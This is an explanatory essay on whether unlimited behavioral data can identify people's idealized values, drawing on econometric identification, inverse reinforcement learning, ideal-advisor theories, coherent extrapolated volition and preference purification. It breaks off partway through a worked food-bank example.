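# Can observable data identify idealized human values?

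## What does it mean for data to identify a person's values?

Nobody can observe a person's values directly, so economists, psychologists and computer scientists infer them from what people do, write and say. In dynamic discrete choice, a branch of this work, economists look at a series of choices and ask which preferences would explain them. Computer scientists use a closely related method, inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), to work back from observed behavior to a function that scores outcomes. Rawat and Rust (2026) survey both fields in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The largest published application they know of fitted 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips to learn how travelers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery.

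Some accounts of what is good for a person, and some proposals for what an AI system should pursue, rely on *idealized values*, meaning what a person would want if she were better informed, more consistent and had reflected for longer. Her *current values*, such as the preferences behind her drive to work, belong to someone who exists now, whereas her idealized values are those she would have after changes that mostly have not happened. Would unlimited data about people as they are now be enough to identify their idealized values?

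That is a question about identification. *Estimation* means approximating an unknown from a finite sample. *Identification* concerns whether unlimited data of a given kind, together with stated assumptions, would single out the true value of the unknown. If they would not, a larger sample cannot help. (Usage varies a good deal. Lewbel (2019), in *The Identification Zoo*, counts over two dozen terms for identification in econometrics, the part of economics that studies inference from data.)

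### A sum that more data cannot split

Suppose a volunteer turns up at a food bank partly because she cares about helping and partly because she likes the company. The strengths of these two motives are $a$ and $b$, respectively. Each shift gives an observer a reading of $a+b$, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 2. The true values are $a=7$ and $b=3$.

After 100 shifts, the average reading has a standard error of 0.2 around the true sum of 10. The standard error falls to 0.02 after 10,000 shifts and 0.002 after a million. With enough shifts, the observer can estimate the sum to any precision, but can't learn how it is split, because the pairs (7, 3), (5, 5) and (1, 9) all give the same probabilities for the readings at every sample size.

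The split might matter. Suppose that after long reflection she would care about helping as much as she does now but would no longer care about the company. Her idealized attachment to the food bank is then 7, but an observer who knows the exact sum but not the split cannot tell whether it is 7 or 1.

A different kind of data would help, such as readings from shifts she works alone, which depend only on $a$. So would an assumption. Dominitz and Manski (2025) say in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* that collecting more data in the same way doesn't reduce identification problems in surveys and medical trials either. Assumptions help by shrinking the *identified set*, which contains every value of the unknown that is consistent with unlimited data and the assumptions made so far.

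| Assumptions about the two motives | Values of $a$ that unlimited data still allow |
|---|---|
| None | Any number |
| Neither motive is negative | 0 to 10 |
| In addition, $a$ is at least as large as $b$ | 5 to 10 |
| In addition, $b$ equals 3 | 7 |

*What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects* (2026) gives the standard names for these cases. In the top row, the data carry no identifying information about $a$. The middle rows are *partial identification*, where the identified set excludes at least one possibility but still has more than one member. The bottom row is *point identification*.

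The bottom row is somewhat suspect, because an observer who assumed that $b$ equals 5 would conclude that $a$ equals 5, with the same tiny standard error and an equally good fit. She would be wrong, and observing more shifts would not reveal the error.

### Koopmans and the formal test

The economist Tjalling Koopmans gave the property its name. In *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction* (1949), he divides inference into two steps. The first, where sample size matters, infers the probability distribution that generates the observations. The second infers the underlying behavior from that distribution. Koopmans assumes the first step is complete, which no finite sample can achieve, to isolate "the limits to which inference even from an infinite number of observations is subject".

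He calls a complete specification of the unknowns a *structure*, and the set of structures the investigator is prepared to consider a *model*. For the volunteer, a structure is a particular pair $(a,b)$ with a noise distribution, and each row of the table is a different model.

Koopmans's leading example is a market. Each period yields one price and one quantity, at the point where a demand line crosses a supply line, and both lines shift for reasons nobody records. Koopmans imagines a prankster who adds two thirds of the demand equation to one third of the supply equation and presents the result as demand. Every observation that fits the real equations also fits the fake one, so as long as the fake has a plausible slope, no statistical test can show that it is fake. If rainfall affects supply but not demand, the fake can be detected, because it includes rainfall and a demand equation should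 not. Identification thus depends on what the investigator may assume. It sometimes also depends on the facts, since the fake would again be undetectable if rainfall turned out to have no effect on supply.

In a more encouraging example from Koopmans, demand depends on price, this year's income and last year's income, while supply depends on price alone. Observations cannot identify how strongly demand responds to price, but they can identify the ratio between the effects of the two incomes. A feature of a structure can therefore be identified even when the structure as a whole is not, so it makes sense to ask whether data identify a particular target.

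Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, turn this into a test for the case of values. Let $R$ stand for one complete way that a person's values could be. A *data source* is a function $f$, where $f(R)$ is everything that unlimited data of that kind would show if $R$ were true. The *target* is another function $g$, where $g(R)$ is the thing one wants to know. The data source identifies the target if, for all $R_1$ and $R_2$ in the model,

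$$f(R_1)=f(R_2)\;\Longrightarrow\; g(R_1)=g(R_2).$$

Data identify a target if any two sets of values that would produce the same data agree about the target. For the volunteer, the data are given by $f(a,b)=a+b$. They don't identify the target $g(a,b)=a$, since (7, 3) and (5, 5) both produce 10 but have different values of $a$. They do identify whether she would still come if staying at home were worth 8 to her, because that depends only on the sum.

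This restates a standard notion. Dufour and Hsiao (2006) give the textbook form, in which a function of the unknowns is identifiable if all "observationally equivalent" structures assign it the same value. *A general theory of identification* (Basse and Bojinov, 2020) extends the definition to problems without a statistical model and distinguishes identification in general from identification at the data one actually has. In the volunteer example, the data do not identify $a$ in general. But if neither motive can be negative and their sum turns out to be 0, both must be 0, so the data identify $a$ in that one case.

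Skalse and colleagues show that anything computed from an ambiguous object inherits its ambiguity. If the data do not distinguish $R_1$ from $R_2$, then no processing of the data will, however capable the system that does it. Dominitz and Manski go further and report no indication that today's dominant AI architecture will outperform people on missing-data problems. That forecast may soon be out of date, but the logical point does not depend on it. A very capable system might think of observing the solo shifts, or find a better argument for some assumption, but it could not split the sum by analyzing the sum alone.

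### Weak assumptions first

Manski (2026) writes in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* that researchers treated identification as all or nothing for most of the twentieth century. Either the data and assumptions gave a single answer, or there was nothing to report. Researchers therefore added assumptions, including ones they found hard to defend, until they got a single answer. There were scattered exceptions from the 1930s on, but the systematic study of partial identification took shape only in the 1990s, with Manski as a central figure.

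His basic example is missing data. Suppose a survey asks a yes-or-no question, 67.1 percent of the sample respond, and 60 percent of those say yes. (Dominitz and Manski quote this response rate for the main US household labor survey in July 2025; the 60 percent is invented.) The respondents who say yes make up $0.671\times0.60$, or about 40 percent, of the sample. The nonrespondents could add anywhere from 0 to 32.9 percentage points, so the share of the whole population that would say yes lies between about 40 and 73 percent. A survey a thousand times larger with the same response rate would leave this range just as wide.

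If an analyst assumes that non-respondents differ from respondents by at most 10 points, the range narrows to between 57 and 63 percent. If she assumes they do not differ at all, as is common practice, she gets exactly 60.

Manski advises first finding out what the data imply under assumptions that almost anyone would accept, then adding stronger ones and seeing what each contributes. One of his two main reasons is that people who disagree about the strong assumptions can still agree on conclusions drawn from weak ones. The other is that conclusions become less credible as the assumptions behind them get stronger, which he calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility, so a reader needs to know how much of a precise answer came from the data.

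The usual complaint is that the resulting bounds are too wide to be useful. The statistician William Cochran made this complaint in 1977 about error calculations he had helped propose for surveys with missing answers. Recent US election polls commonly have response rates below 2 percent, so with no assumption about the people who do not respond, the bound on a candidate's support would be at least 98 percentage points wide. This is a good reason not to stop at the first step, but the step is still worth taking because the width of the bound shows how much any narrower estimate depends on the later assumptions.

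Idealized values look like an extreme case of the same problem. If a person has not reflected in the specified way, what she would value after doing so is a missing outcome, like a patient's response to a treatment she did not receive in a medical trial. If no one has reflected in that way, the response rate is zero, and the bound without assumptions covers every possibility. A narrower bound requires an assumption that connects what people are like now with what they would be like after reflection. Skalse and colleagues apply Manski's approach to inferring values. They describe the ambiguity that remains under given assumptions, whereas researchers in their field had commonly added constraints until one answer was left.

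### Infinitely many choices and very many choices

*Preference Identification* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2018) shows that even when a target is identified, gathering more data does not always lead to a good estimate of it.

They imagine an experimenter who offers a subject one pair of options after another and records the choices. In a simple case, the options are the numbers from 0 to 1, and the subject always prefers the larger. The experimenter eventually offers every pair of fractions strictly between 0 and 1. She assumes only that the preference is *continuous*, meaning that if one option is strictly better than another, options very close to the first are strictly better than options very close to the second. Together, continuity and the full infinite record determine the entire preference, including the ranking of 1 above 0, which she never tested.

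If the experiment stops after any finite number of pairs, even a billion, gaps remain between 0 and the smallest fraction offered and between the largest and 1. A continuous preference can reverse direction inside those gaps, so some preference always fits every choice so far and still ranks 0 strictly above 1.

For any continuous preference the subject has, there is a sequence of preferences that converges to complete indifference among all options, even though each one fits all the choices observed up to that point. These preferences are like curves that pass through every tested point but swing more and more wildly in between. An experimenter who accepted any preference that fits could end up concluding that the subject does not care about anything.

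Restricting the candidate preferences fixes this. If some options are objectively larger than others, and both the subject and the candidate preferences rank larger options higher, then under mild further conditions every sequence of preferences that fit the data converges to the subject's true preference. *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert 2019) uses a more general condition, *local strictness*, which rules out large regions of indifference. It requires that whenever one option is at least as good as another, some option close to the first is strictly better than some option close to the second. With some technical conditions, local strictness gives convergence even when the subject makes mistakes, so long as she picks the better option more than half the time.

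It is unclear how much this helps with identifying values. Assuming that more is better is reasonable for money. Chambers and colleagues note that it is unreasonable for school places, for example, because it would require everyone to rank the schools alike. Ways of life seem more like schools than like money. The convergence results also assume that some preference generated the choices. If none did, the estimates may not converge to anything well behaved.

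Identification is therefore necessary for learning someone's values from data, and it is not sufficient. (A guess about an unidentified target can be correct, of course. The data just give no way of knowing that it is.)

### Decision problems

Most of the formal results about inferring values use one mathematical setting, the *Markov decision process*. The volunteer can illustrate it. At each step she is in some *state*, such as rested or tired. She takes an *action*: go to the shift, or stay at home. *Transitions* give the probability of each next state; going while rested might leave her tired the next day with probability 0.6. A *reward function* $R$ gives a number to each step, that is, to each combination of state, action and next state, and it serves as the formal stand-in for her values. A *discount rate* $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 shrinks later rewards, so that with $\gamma=0.9$ a reward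 of 10 three steps ahead counts for $0.9^3\times10=7.29$ now. The total she stands to gain from a course of events is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}).$$

A *policy* represents behavior formally by giving the probability of each action in every state. An *optimal* policy maximizes the expected total.

People do not follow optimal policies, so a model of their behavior must specify how their reward function leads to what they do. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call this link the *planner*, a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy, $p(R)=\pi$. The planner contains all of a person's rationality and biases. They also assume that the observer knows the policy perfectly, which removes sampling error and leaves only the question of identification.

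The most popular planner is *Boltzmann-rational*. Such an agent takes better actions more often, according to the formula

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{\exp(\beta A(s,a))}{\sum_{a'}\exp(\beta A(s,a'))}.$$

Here $A(s,a)$ is 0 for the best action and negative for any other, by the amount of long-run reward that the agent gives up by taking that action now and acting optimally afterwards. The number $\beta$ measures how reliably she chooses well. With two actions that differ by 1 in long-run reward, she takes the better one 73 percent of the time if $\beta=1$ and 95 percent of the time if $\beta=3$. (What the 73 percent fixes is the product of $\beta$ and the difference, so there is an unsplit quantity here as well.)

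There are at least three ways to explain why she takes the other action 27 percent of the time. Armstrong and Mindermann read the formula as a description of imperfect planning, in which those choices are errors. Economists derive the same formula, for a one-step choice, from an agent who never errs. She has private reasons that vary from day to day and that the observer cannot see, and given those reasons she always takes her best option. In a third reading, she likes randomness in itself. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that the second and third versions, suitably scaled, produce the same distribution of observed behavior in decision problems of any length, so no record of states and actions can distinguish them. If the target $g$ is how often she chooses against her own values, behavior in a one-step choice does not identify it, because the first two readings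 fit the same behavior but give different values of $g$.

Behavior can identify some facts about an agent's values even when it leaves her reward function ambiguous. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) considers agents whose choices follow a softmax formula of this kind. Such an agent's behavior identifies how much better one policy is than another according to her own reward function, provided that the transitions and the discount rate are the same as when she was observed. If either changes, her behavior generally no longer identifies this difference.

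For idealized values, $g$ must map a person as she is to what she would value after some specified improvement. We have to write down this function before we can apply the test.

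## What is an idealized value target, and is there only one?

The simplest account of what is good for a person counts whatever he wants, without idealization, but it goes wrong when he wants something by mistake. Muehlhauser and Williamson (2013), writing on the forum LessWrong, give the example of someone who wants to drink from a glass because he thinks it holds water, when it holds bleach. Since at least Henry Sidgwick in 1874, philosophers have answered that what is good for him is what he would want if he knew better. They disagree about how much more he would have to know, and about what else about him may change.

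### Informed selves and ideal advisors

*Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer 2011) describes successive repairs to the simple account. A person told everything about one option may still not understand the information, may know nothing about the alternatives, and may not know what living through any of them would be like. A thorough version therefore gives him full information about every life open to him, the intellect to understand it, experience of all those lives, and *instrumental rationality*, the ability to choose means that suit his ends.

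Becoming fully informed can change a person a lot. Shemmer imagines an uneducated laborer whose fully informed self has learned mathematics and discovered the joy of proving theorems. That self would like a hard problem to work on, but that desire has little bearing on what would be good for the laborer. In Muehlhauser and Williamson's more everyday example, someone who wants to see a film should look up when it starts, but his fully informed self already knows and has no wish to look.

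In 1986 Peter Railton proposed treating a person's informed self as an advisor. On his account, a person's good is "what he would want himself to want" if he considered his actual situation with full and vivid information and no errors of reasoning. For example, the advisor already knows when a film starts, but would want his uninformed self to look it up. Philosophers call accounts of this type *ideal-advisor theories*.

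Richard Brandt had set a less demanding standard in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). He called a desire rational if it would survive repeated, vivid confrontation with the relevant facts available at the time. Under the stricter standard in Michael Smith's *The Moral Problem* (1994), a fully rational person has every relevant true belief, no false ones, and a coherent and well-justified set of desires. On his view, we have reason to do what the fully rational version of ourselves would want us to do in our actual circumstances. Smith also thought that all fully rational people would agree about what to do in any given circumstances, and that if they would not, there are no such reasons.

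### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) looks for a goal to give an AI far more capable than people. He begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, although the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A would not really help him. Yudkowsky uses *volition* for the sense in which Fred wants box B.

The full proposal, usually shortened to CEV, extends this to everyone. The AI would act on what people would wish if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had matured together. It would act where those wishes agree, and it would follow people's own wishes about how to carry out the procedure.

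Idealizing a person's values can involve more than supplying missing facts, as a harder case shows. Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people, but his real reason is that he hates Steve. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If his hatred faded, he would be horrified at his earlier plan, so Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of Fred's volition. But Fred has made no mistake about Steve that a fact would correct. The procedure gives priority to one part of Fred over another because it is the part he wishes to be.

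Yudkowsky names three things that can go wrong in extrapolation. *Spread* means that the extrapolation has several likely outcomes. *Muddle* means that it contradicts itself, as when Fred would refuse a banana if he got one and complain if he didn't. *Distance* measures how hard it would be to explain the result to the present Fred. All three should weaken the case for acting more than the case for holding back. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that our remote future selves would greatly value cheesecake, for reasons we cannot grasp. Yudkowsky would not have the AI fill our lives with cheesecake, but he would probably have it stop people from destroying existing cheesecakes.

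| Proposal | What it improves | What it holds fixed | Whose wishes count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brandt | Exposure to available facts | How the person's desires respond to facts | Her own, afterwards |
| Railton | Information and reasoning about means | Her actual situation | Her informed self's, on her behalf |
| Smith | Beliefs, and the coherence of her desires | Her actual circumstances | Her rational self's, which should match everyone else's |
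| Yudkowsky | Knowledge, thinking, character and social growth | Only the starting point, people's present minds | Everyone's, where they agree |

### Three ways to miss the target

All four proposals have the same form,

$$v^*=I(\theta,w),$$

where $\theta$ describes the person as she is now, $w$ is the facts she would learn, $I$ is the *idealization procedure* and $v^*$ is what she would value at the end. When we ask whether data identify her idealized values, $I$ is the target function.

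The description $\theta$ has to include how a person changes her mind, as well as what she values now. Two food-bank volunteers may both give helping a weight of 7 and company a weight of 3, and behave identically, even though reflection would lead only one of them to stop wanting company. Even a complete account of their current values would therefore not determine their idealized values.

The idealized target $v^*$ may not be unique, because it can depend on the order in which a person receives the same information. Suppose that idealizing the volunteer means having her read two texts. A memoir about loneliness would add 5 to the weight she gives company, and an essay in praise of single-mindedness would lead her to drop whichever motive is weaker. She starts at 7 for helping and 3 for company. If she reads the memoir first, company rises to 8, she drops helping after reading the essay,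 and she ends at 0 for helping and 8 for company. If she reads the essay first, she drops company, the memoir brings it back to 5, and she ends at 7 for helping and 5 for company.

- **The procedure is unspecified.** If we ask only what she would value "after reading everything relevant", without saying what is relevant or in what order she reads it, we have not finished asking the question.
- **The output is indeterminate.** If the procedure explicitly allows both orders and favors neither, it is fully specified and still gives two answers. They agree that she would go on valuing company and disagree about helping.
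- **The output is determinate but hidden.** If the procedure puts the memoir first, she has exactly one set of idealized values. But an observer who knows only that her two weights sum to 10 cannot work it out. From 7 and 3 she would end up caring only about company, while from 8 and 2 she would end up caring only about helping.

Only the hidden output is a failure of identification, and better data, such as shifts she works alone, could repair it. No amount of data about the volunteer settles which order we meant, or turns two permitted answers into one. (Whether reading order has effects like this on real people is a matter for experiment.)

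Yudkowsky's notion of spread groups some of these together. He counts an outcome as spread out if it depends on quantum chance, on facts that are fixed but unknown, or on a calculation too long to carry out. Chance makes the outcome indeterminate, though its probabilities may be definite. If the outcome depends on fixed but unknown facts, it is determinate, and the question is whether data could reveal those facts. A calculation that is too long is a separate problem, because data might identify the answer even though nobody could compute it.

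Yudkowsky more or less admits that CEV as he wrote it is also unspecified. The AI takes in Fred's brain state and other knowledge, does "something complicated", and produces a volition. He points out that one could attach the same label to a process that replaces Fred with a potted plant and reads the waving of its leaves. He rules this process out because Fred would object to it.

However, Fred's objections alone can't settle which procedure to use, because his present wishes about the procedure may be ignorant or may conflict. If we consult his idealized wishes instead, we need a procedure for idealizing them. We could require that the Fred a procedure produces approve of it, but that requirement is too easy to satisfy, since a procedure that turned Fred into a fanatical stamp collector might well leave him grateful for it.

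### Can one advisor compare every life?

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that the approach would be unworkable even if someone specified full information in detail. According to Muehlhauser and Williamson, his argument starts from the claims that a person can evaluate some lives only by experiencing them, and that experiencing one life can leave her unable to experience another without bias. For example, a nun's life would be different if she remembered forty years as a gambler.

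The most plausible way round this is amnesia. The advisor lives one life, forgets it, lives the next, and recovers all the memories at the end. Sobel replies that remembering a life from such a changed outlook may be very unlike living it, so the memories may not equip her to judge it. The process might also drive her mad, and if she stays sane, she may find her ordinary self so limited that she would be better off dead, much as we might think of our own lives after a severe brain injury. And since her outlook would keep changing, there would be a series of advisors who may disagree, with no obvious reason to prefer any one of them.

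Connie Rosati reached a similar conclusion in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), which Norlin (1995) reviewed. Choosing between two flavors of ice cream barely changes a person's tastes, but choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of determined obtuseness means choosing which sensibilities to develop and which to destroy. Fully appreciating either life requires already being a certain sort of person. An advisor who could appreciate both would be so changeable that she had no personality of her own on which to base a preference.

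Norlin answers that Rosati shows only that the advisor is hard to imagine, not that she is impossible. He adds that the argument applies only to advisors who know everything about the options. If "fully informed" meant knowing all that this person is capable of knowing, Rosati might accept the account. This seems right, but what a person is capable of knowing depends on how she learns it, so limiting the advisor in this way brings back the question of which books she reads first.

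A defender can also deny that one must live a life to judge it. Most of us are confident, without having tried both, that a life with constant severe pain is worse than the same life without it. Sobel and Rosati can accept this, because their argument requires only that some pairs of lives cannot be compared. But then the argument supports the modest conclusion that idealized values rank some lives but not others.

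Muehlhauser and Williamson offer a different defense. Ideal-advisor theorists are trying to say what a person's good is, so they need a plausible answer in every case. CEV is a method for an AI to find out roughly what is good for her, so it can tolerate mistakes. They suggest a parliament, an idea adapted from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The AI simulates many versions of the person, developed from different starting times and along different paths, and lets a selection of them vote and trade. No member has to live every life, so amnesia isn't needed, and the members' differing views are handled by voting. They concede that this may not help with Sobel's worry about being better off dead.

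But a parliament needs rules, and the rules can decide the outcome. Suppose three members rank three lives. One ranks them A, B, C, another B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Majorities then prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. If the members vote on two lives at a time and keep the winner, whichever life enters last wins. Trading might break the cycle, but then the result depends on what each member has to trade. The choice of members also matters. Muehlhauser and Williamson note that if most possible lives would drive the person mad, choosing members at random could produce "a vote by the mad".

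It is also unclear what a parliament that tolerates mistakes could be mistaken about. If some fact other than its verdict determines what is good for the person, the parliament is a way to estimate what is good for them, and its proponents should say what that fact is. Otherwise, the parliament's verdict is itself the target, and its rules need a justification that doesn't appeal to accuracy.

Even a single advisor with a clear view of every life would need a rule for giving advice. Shemmer points out that the advisor cannot just report what she wants for herself, because the actual person differs from her, and cannot report whatever she wants for him, because she might wish him ill. Requiring her to be benevolent makes the theory circular, since benevolence means wanting what is good for someone. In one of Shemmer's examples, full information leads the advisor to a religious conversion that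 reason permits but does not require. The advisor would like the actual person to convert too, though he has no good reason to.

Rosati also doubts that people have to care what their advisors want. Someone who hates chocolate need not order chocolate pie just because an imaginary chocolate-loving self would like him to. Sarch (2010) rejects the principle behind this, that nothing can be good for a person unless she is capable of caring about it. Beaulieu replies to Rosati in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* by counting a person's ideals about what kind of person to be among her existing motives. This dispute is about the authority of idealized values, which could be fully determinate even if the person didn't care about them.

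The standard can also change depending on what the person chooses. In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, Bykvist considers a man who knows that he will prefer to be single if he marries and will prefer to be married if he stays single. He already knows what he would prefer after each choice, so his difficulty doesn't come from ignorance of the consequences.

### Is there a rational chooser underneath?

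Economists have had an argument parallel to Sobel and Rosati's doubts about the person idealization produces, but about the person it starts with. Many behavioral economists assume that people have coherent preferences but that lapses of attention, knowledge, reasoning or self-control prevent them from acting on those preferences. These economists try to reconstruct the preferences by removing the effects of the lapses, which the philosopher Daniel Hausman calls *preference purification*. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object that this approach treats a human being as a rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, and that nobody has shown that such an agent exists.

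In a 1990 experiment, researchers asked some students to choose between a coffee mug and various sums of money. They gave other students the mug and asked at what prices they would sell it back. Both groups faced the same possible outcomes, a mug or money, but the median valuation was \$3.12 among the choosers and \$7.12 among the sellers. The gap looks irrational, but we can't tell from it whether the sellers valued the mug too highly or the choosers valued it too little.

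Their main argument concerns Joe, who takes either cake or fruit at a cafeteria, depending on which stands out more on the counter. They give him a counterpart called SuperReasoner, who has Einstein's intelligence, Gandhi's self-control, a vast memory and knowledge of every published fact, but otherwise has the same feelings as Joe. SuperReasoner knows precisely what fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. He may still be unable to work out which matters more, because nobody has shown that any calculation turns those facts into a single right answer. If his reasons leave the question open, he can follow his inclination without breaking any rule of reasoning, and like Joe, he is inclined to take whatever stands out.

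So the display might affect Joe's choice just as much even if all his errors were removed. If a rational agent must rank every pair of options, SuperReasoner would have to rank cake and fruit, arbitrarily if necessary, but Infante and colleagues say that Joe has this preference in only "the most tenuous sense". Economists call the display a *frame*, a feature of the situation that affects the choice but not what the person prefers. Here, though, it is disputed whether Joe has any preference between cake and fruit.

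Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plainly mistakes. People facing complicated energy tariffs often fail to choose the cheapest supplier of an identical product, and it is reasonable to assume that they would rather pay less. Suppliers can be ranked by price regardless of anyone's point of view, but there is no such ranking for cake and fruit.

Hausman replied that Joe's wider attitudes can supply what is missing. If Joe generally cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his sugar binges, then health and appearance evidently matter more to him than sweets. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *‘On the Econ within’*, answered that regret depends on context too. Joe regrets eating the cake when he looks at his waistline in the mirror. At the counter, he might equally regret having brought too little money to buy it. If we ask him which of these moments represents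 his true self, he may answer differently at the mirror than at the counter.

Hausman's suggestion still has some merit, because it would be odd to ignore whether Joe regrets the cake in nearly every setting or his regrets are evenly divided. To draw a conclusion from this, however, we need a rule for how much each setting counts, and that rule is part of the idealization procedure.

Bernheim (2016), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, relies on a narrower idea of error. As Sugden describes the method in *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, Bernheim sets aside a choice only if the person misunderstood the options or what they would lead to. For example, Norma picks a yellow box because she misremembers it as containing bananas, when it contains pears. Bernheim sets that choice aside because, had she looked inside the boxes, she would have taken the red one, which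 contains apples. When the remaining choices conflict, he rules out only the judgments about the person's welfare that none of those choices support, and does not declare one choice correct.

Nobody in the mug experiment misunderstood the task. Suppose one person values the mug at \$3.12 as a chooser and \$7.12 as a seller. In either role, she would prefer the mug to \$2 and \$8 to the mug, so her choices settle those comparisons. At \$5, she would take the money as a chooser but keep the mug as a seller, so Bernheim's method leaves that comparison open. Sugden agrees that this part of the method involves no inner rational agent.

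Sugden does object to how Bernheim and two co-authors decided what counts as misunderstanding. They described the same investment to people in two ways, by its final payout and by its rate of return. When someone who didn't understand compound interest valued the investment differently under the two descriptions, they treated her valuation of the stated payout as correct. Sugden replies that the two descriptions are like two languages, neither more correct than the other, and that an untrained person might not value an investment by first working out its payout.

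Bernheim has the stronger argument about this example, at least for people who do reason that way. At 7 percent compounded annually, \$100 grows to about \$761 in 30 years. Someone who forgets to compound expects \$310, and is wrong about how much money she will receive. Someone who is told she will receive \$761 but can't work out the rate still knows how much she will have to spend. The example favors Bernheim because it is about money, which makes it more like the energy tariffs than the cake.

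Other defenders keep the idealization without assuming a hidden agent. According to Sugden, Thoma (2020) treats purified preferences as those a person would reach by reasoning well from her current interests, without altering the fundamental ones. Sugden doubts that even those interests are stable across contexts. Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above*, argues that purification needs only *structural rationality*, meaning that a person's attitudes fit together, and so does not require an inner agent who reasons perfectly.

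If Joe has a coherent ranking underneath his errors, idealization recovers it, and we can sensibly ask whether data would reveal it. If he doesn't, idealization has to construct one, and many coherent rankings may fit his incoherent preferences equally well. Infante and colleagues' argument therefore removes one reason to expect a single answer from CEV. It doesn't refute CEV, which was always partly about constructing values, since it asks who Fred would become. Even complete data on how Joe responds to each arrangement of the counter might not favor cake or fruit, because there might be no further fact about which he prefers.

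### Would everyone's idealized values agree?

A target for humanity also raises the question of whether different people's idealized values would match. In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing … quilt*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) argue that much work on aligning AI rests on an "Axiom of Rational Convergence", the assumption that reasonable people with enough time, information and freedom from bias would come to agree. They name CEV as an example. They consider the axiom doubtful and, like Euclid's postulate about parallel lines, optional. They argue that some disagreements persist even with more education, information and time to think, and that societies hold together anyway because courts, customs and habits of compromise let people live with those who disagree with them. They want AI developers to ask how we can live together instead of looking for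 a single set of human values.

Their evidence comes from people in ordinary conditions, and nobody has yet had the knowledge and time that Smith or Yudkowsky has in mind, so it can't show that fully idealized people would disagree. But it does count against assuming by default that they would agree. This matters most for Smith, because on his view there are no reasons for action unless rational people converge. It doesn't affect an account of one person's good, because Fred could have determinate idealized values that nobody else shares.

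Defenders of CEV can answer that it doesn't assume that everyone's values would fully converge. According to Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later statement of the proposal on a website about AI alignment, the AI should act where people's extrapolated wishes agree and leave the rest alone. For example, nearly everyone might want not to be turned into paperclips while disagreeing about pizza toppings. The AI would then stop anyone from being turned into paperclips and let people choose their own toppings. Agreement need not be unanimous, and it depends on how strong and clear preferences are as well as how many people hold them. Yudkowsky says that a strong, clear preference held by 10 percent of people might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60 percent. He wanted the attempt to fail visibly and safely if human wishes proved too chaotic to extrapolate.

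This is a good answer to the charge that CEV takes agreement for granted, but a weaker one to Leibo and colleagues' further complaint that CEV gives hypothetical people authority over actual ones. There is also some tension in how defenders treat failure. Arbital advises designers to think again if nothing coheres, not even a wish to avoid being turned into paperclips, because they have probably chosen a silly way to extrapolate. That is fair in the paperclip case. But designers who kept revising the procedure until people agreed would learn little from the agreement, and Arbital itself warns against taking a dozen tries.

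Where people's idealized values do conflict, a procedure for combining them can go badly wrong even if every person's values are fully known. An addition to the Arbital page, signed with Yudkowsky's initials, credits Thomas Cederborg with spotting one way. Suppose idealized people bargain over the future, and if they fail to agree, one of them, picked at random, becomes dictator. One percent of them sincerely want everyone else to live in hell. Count a good future as 1 for the others, hell as −100 and nothing at all as 0. Without a deal, the others can expect

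$$0.99\times 1+0.01\times(-100)=-0.01,$$

which is worse than nothing, so they would be willing to hand the 1 percent the entire future in exchange for not being harmed. Yudkowsky agrees that this is more than enough reason to reject the random dictator as a starting point for bargaining. With a different starting point, the same people with the same idealized values would reach a different agreement, so even complete knowledge of what each of them would want does not settle what humanity's target is.

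## If people acted rationally, how much of their values would behavior reveal?

Every idealization procedure starts from the person as she is, so an observer applying one must first learn what she values now. Even if she acts rationally, and he knows her discount rate and has watched her long enough to know her policy exactly, her behavior tells him at most how much is at stake in each choice she faces. It does not tell him what she finds rewarding, or even which situations she would rather be in.

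Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, set out to describe all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. One reward function always qualifies. If every step pays the same, all policies are equally good, so any behavior at all is optimal for someone who is indifferent to everything. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, mention another, which pays a person for doing whatever she in fact does and nothing for doing anything else. (The payment has to be the same in every state, or she might go back to collect a bigger one.)

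According to Cao and colleagues, Ng and Russell chose among reward functions that fit the behavior equally well by picking the one that makes the observed policy outperform the alternatives by the widest margin. The answer is unique only because of this rule, and a person's values may not be the ones that would make her choices most clear-cut.

Assuming that people's choices are noisy looks like a better remedy. Someone indifferent to everything would choose at random, so a Boltzmann-rational person who favors some actions over others is not indifferent. How strongly she favors them also shows how much she thinks is at stake. But a different ambiguity remains, and it is harder to dismiss as a trick.

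### Belonging and joining

Suppose Ruth and Jane volunteer at a food bank. Each is either off the rota (state A) or on it (state B), and each month she can stay or switch. Both have a discount factor of $\gamma=0.9$. Ruth likes being on the rota. Her reward function, $R_1$, is 1 for each month she stays in B and 0 otherwise. Jane likes joining things and hates quitting them. Her reward function, $R_2$, is 9 for entering B, −10 for leaving it, and 0 for staying in either state.

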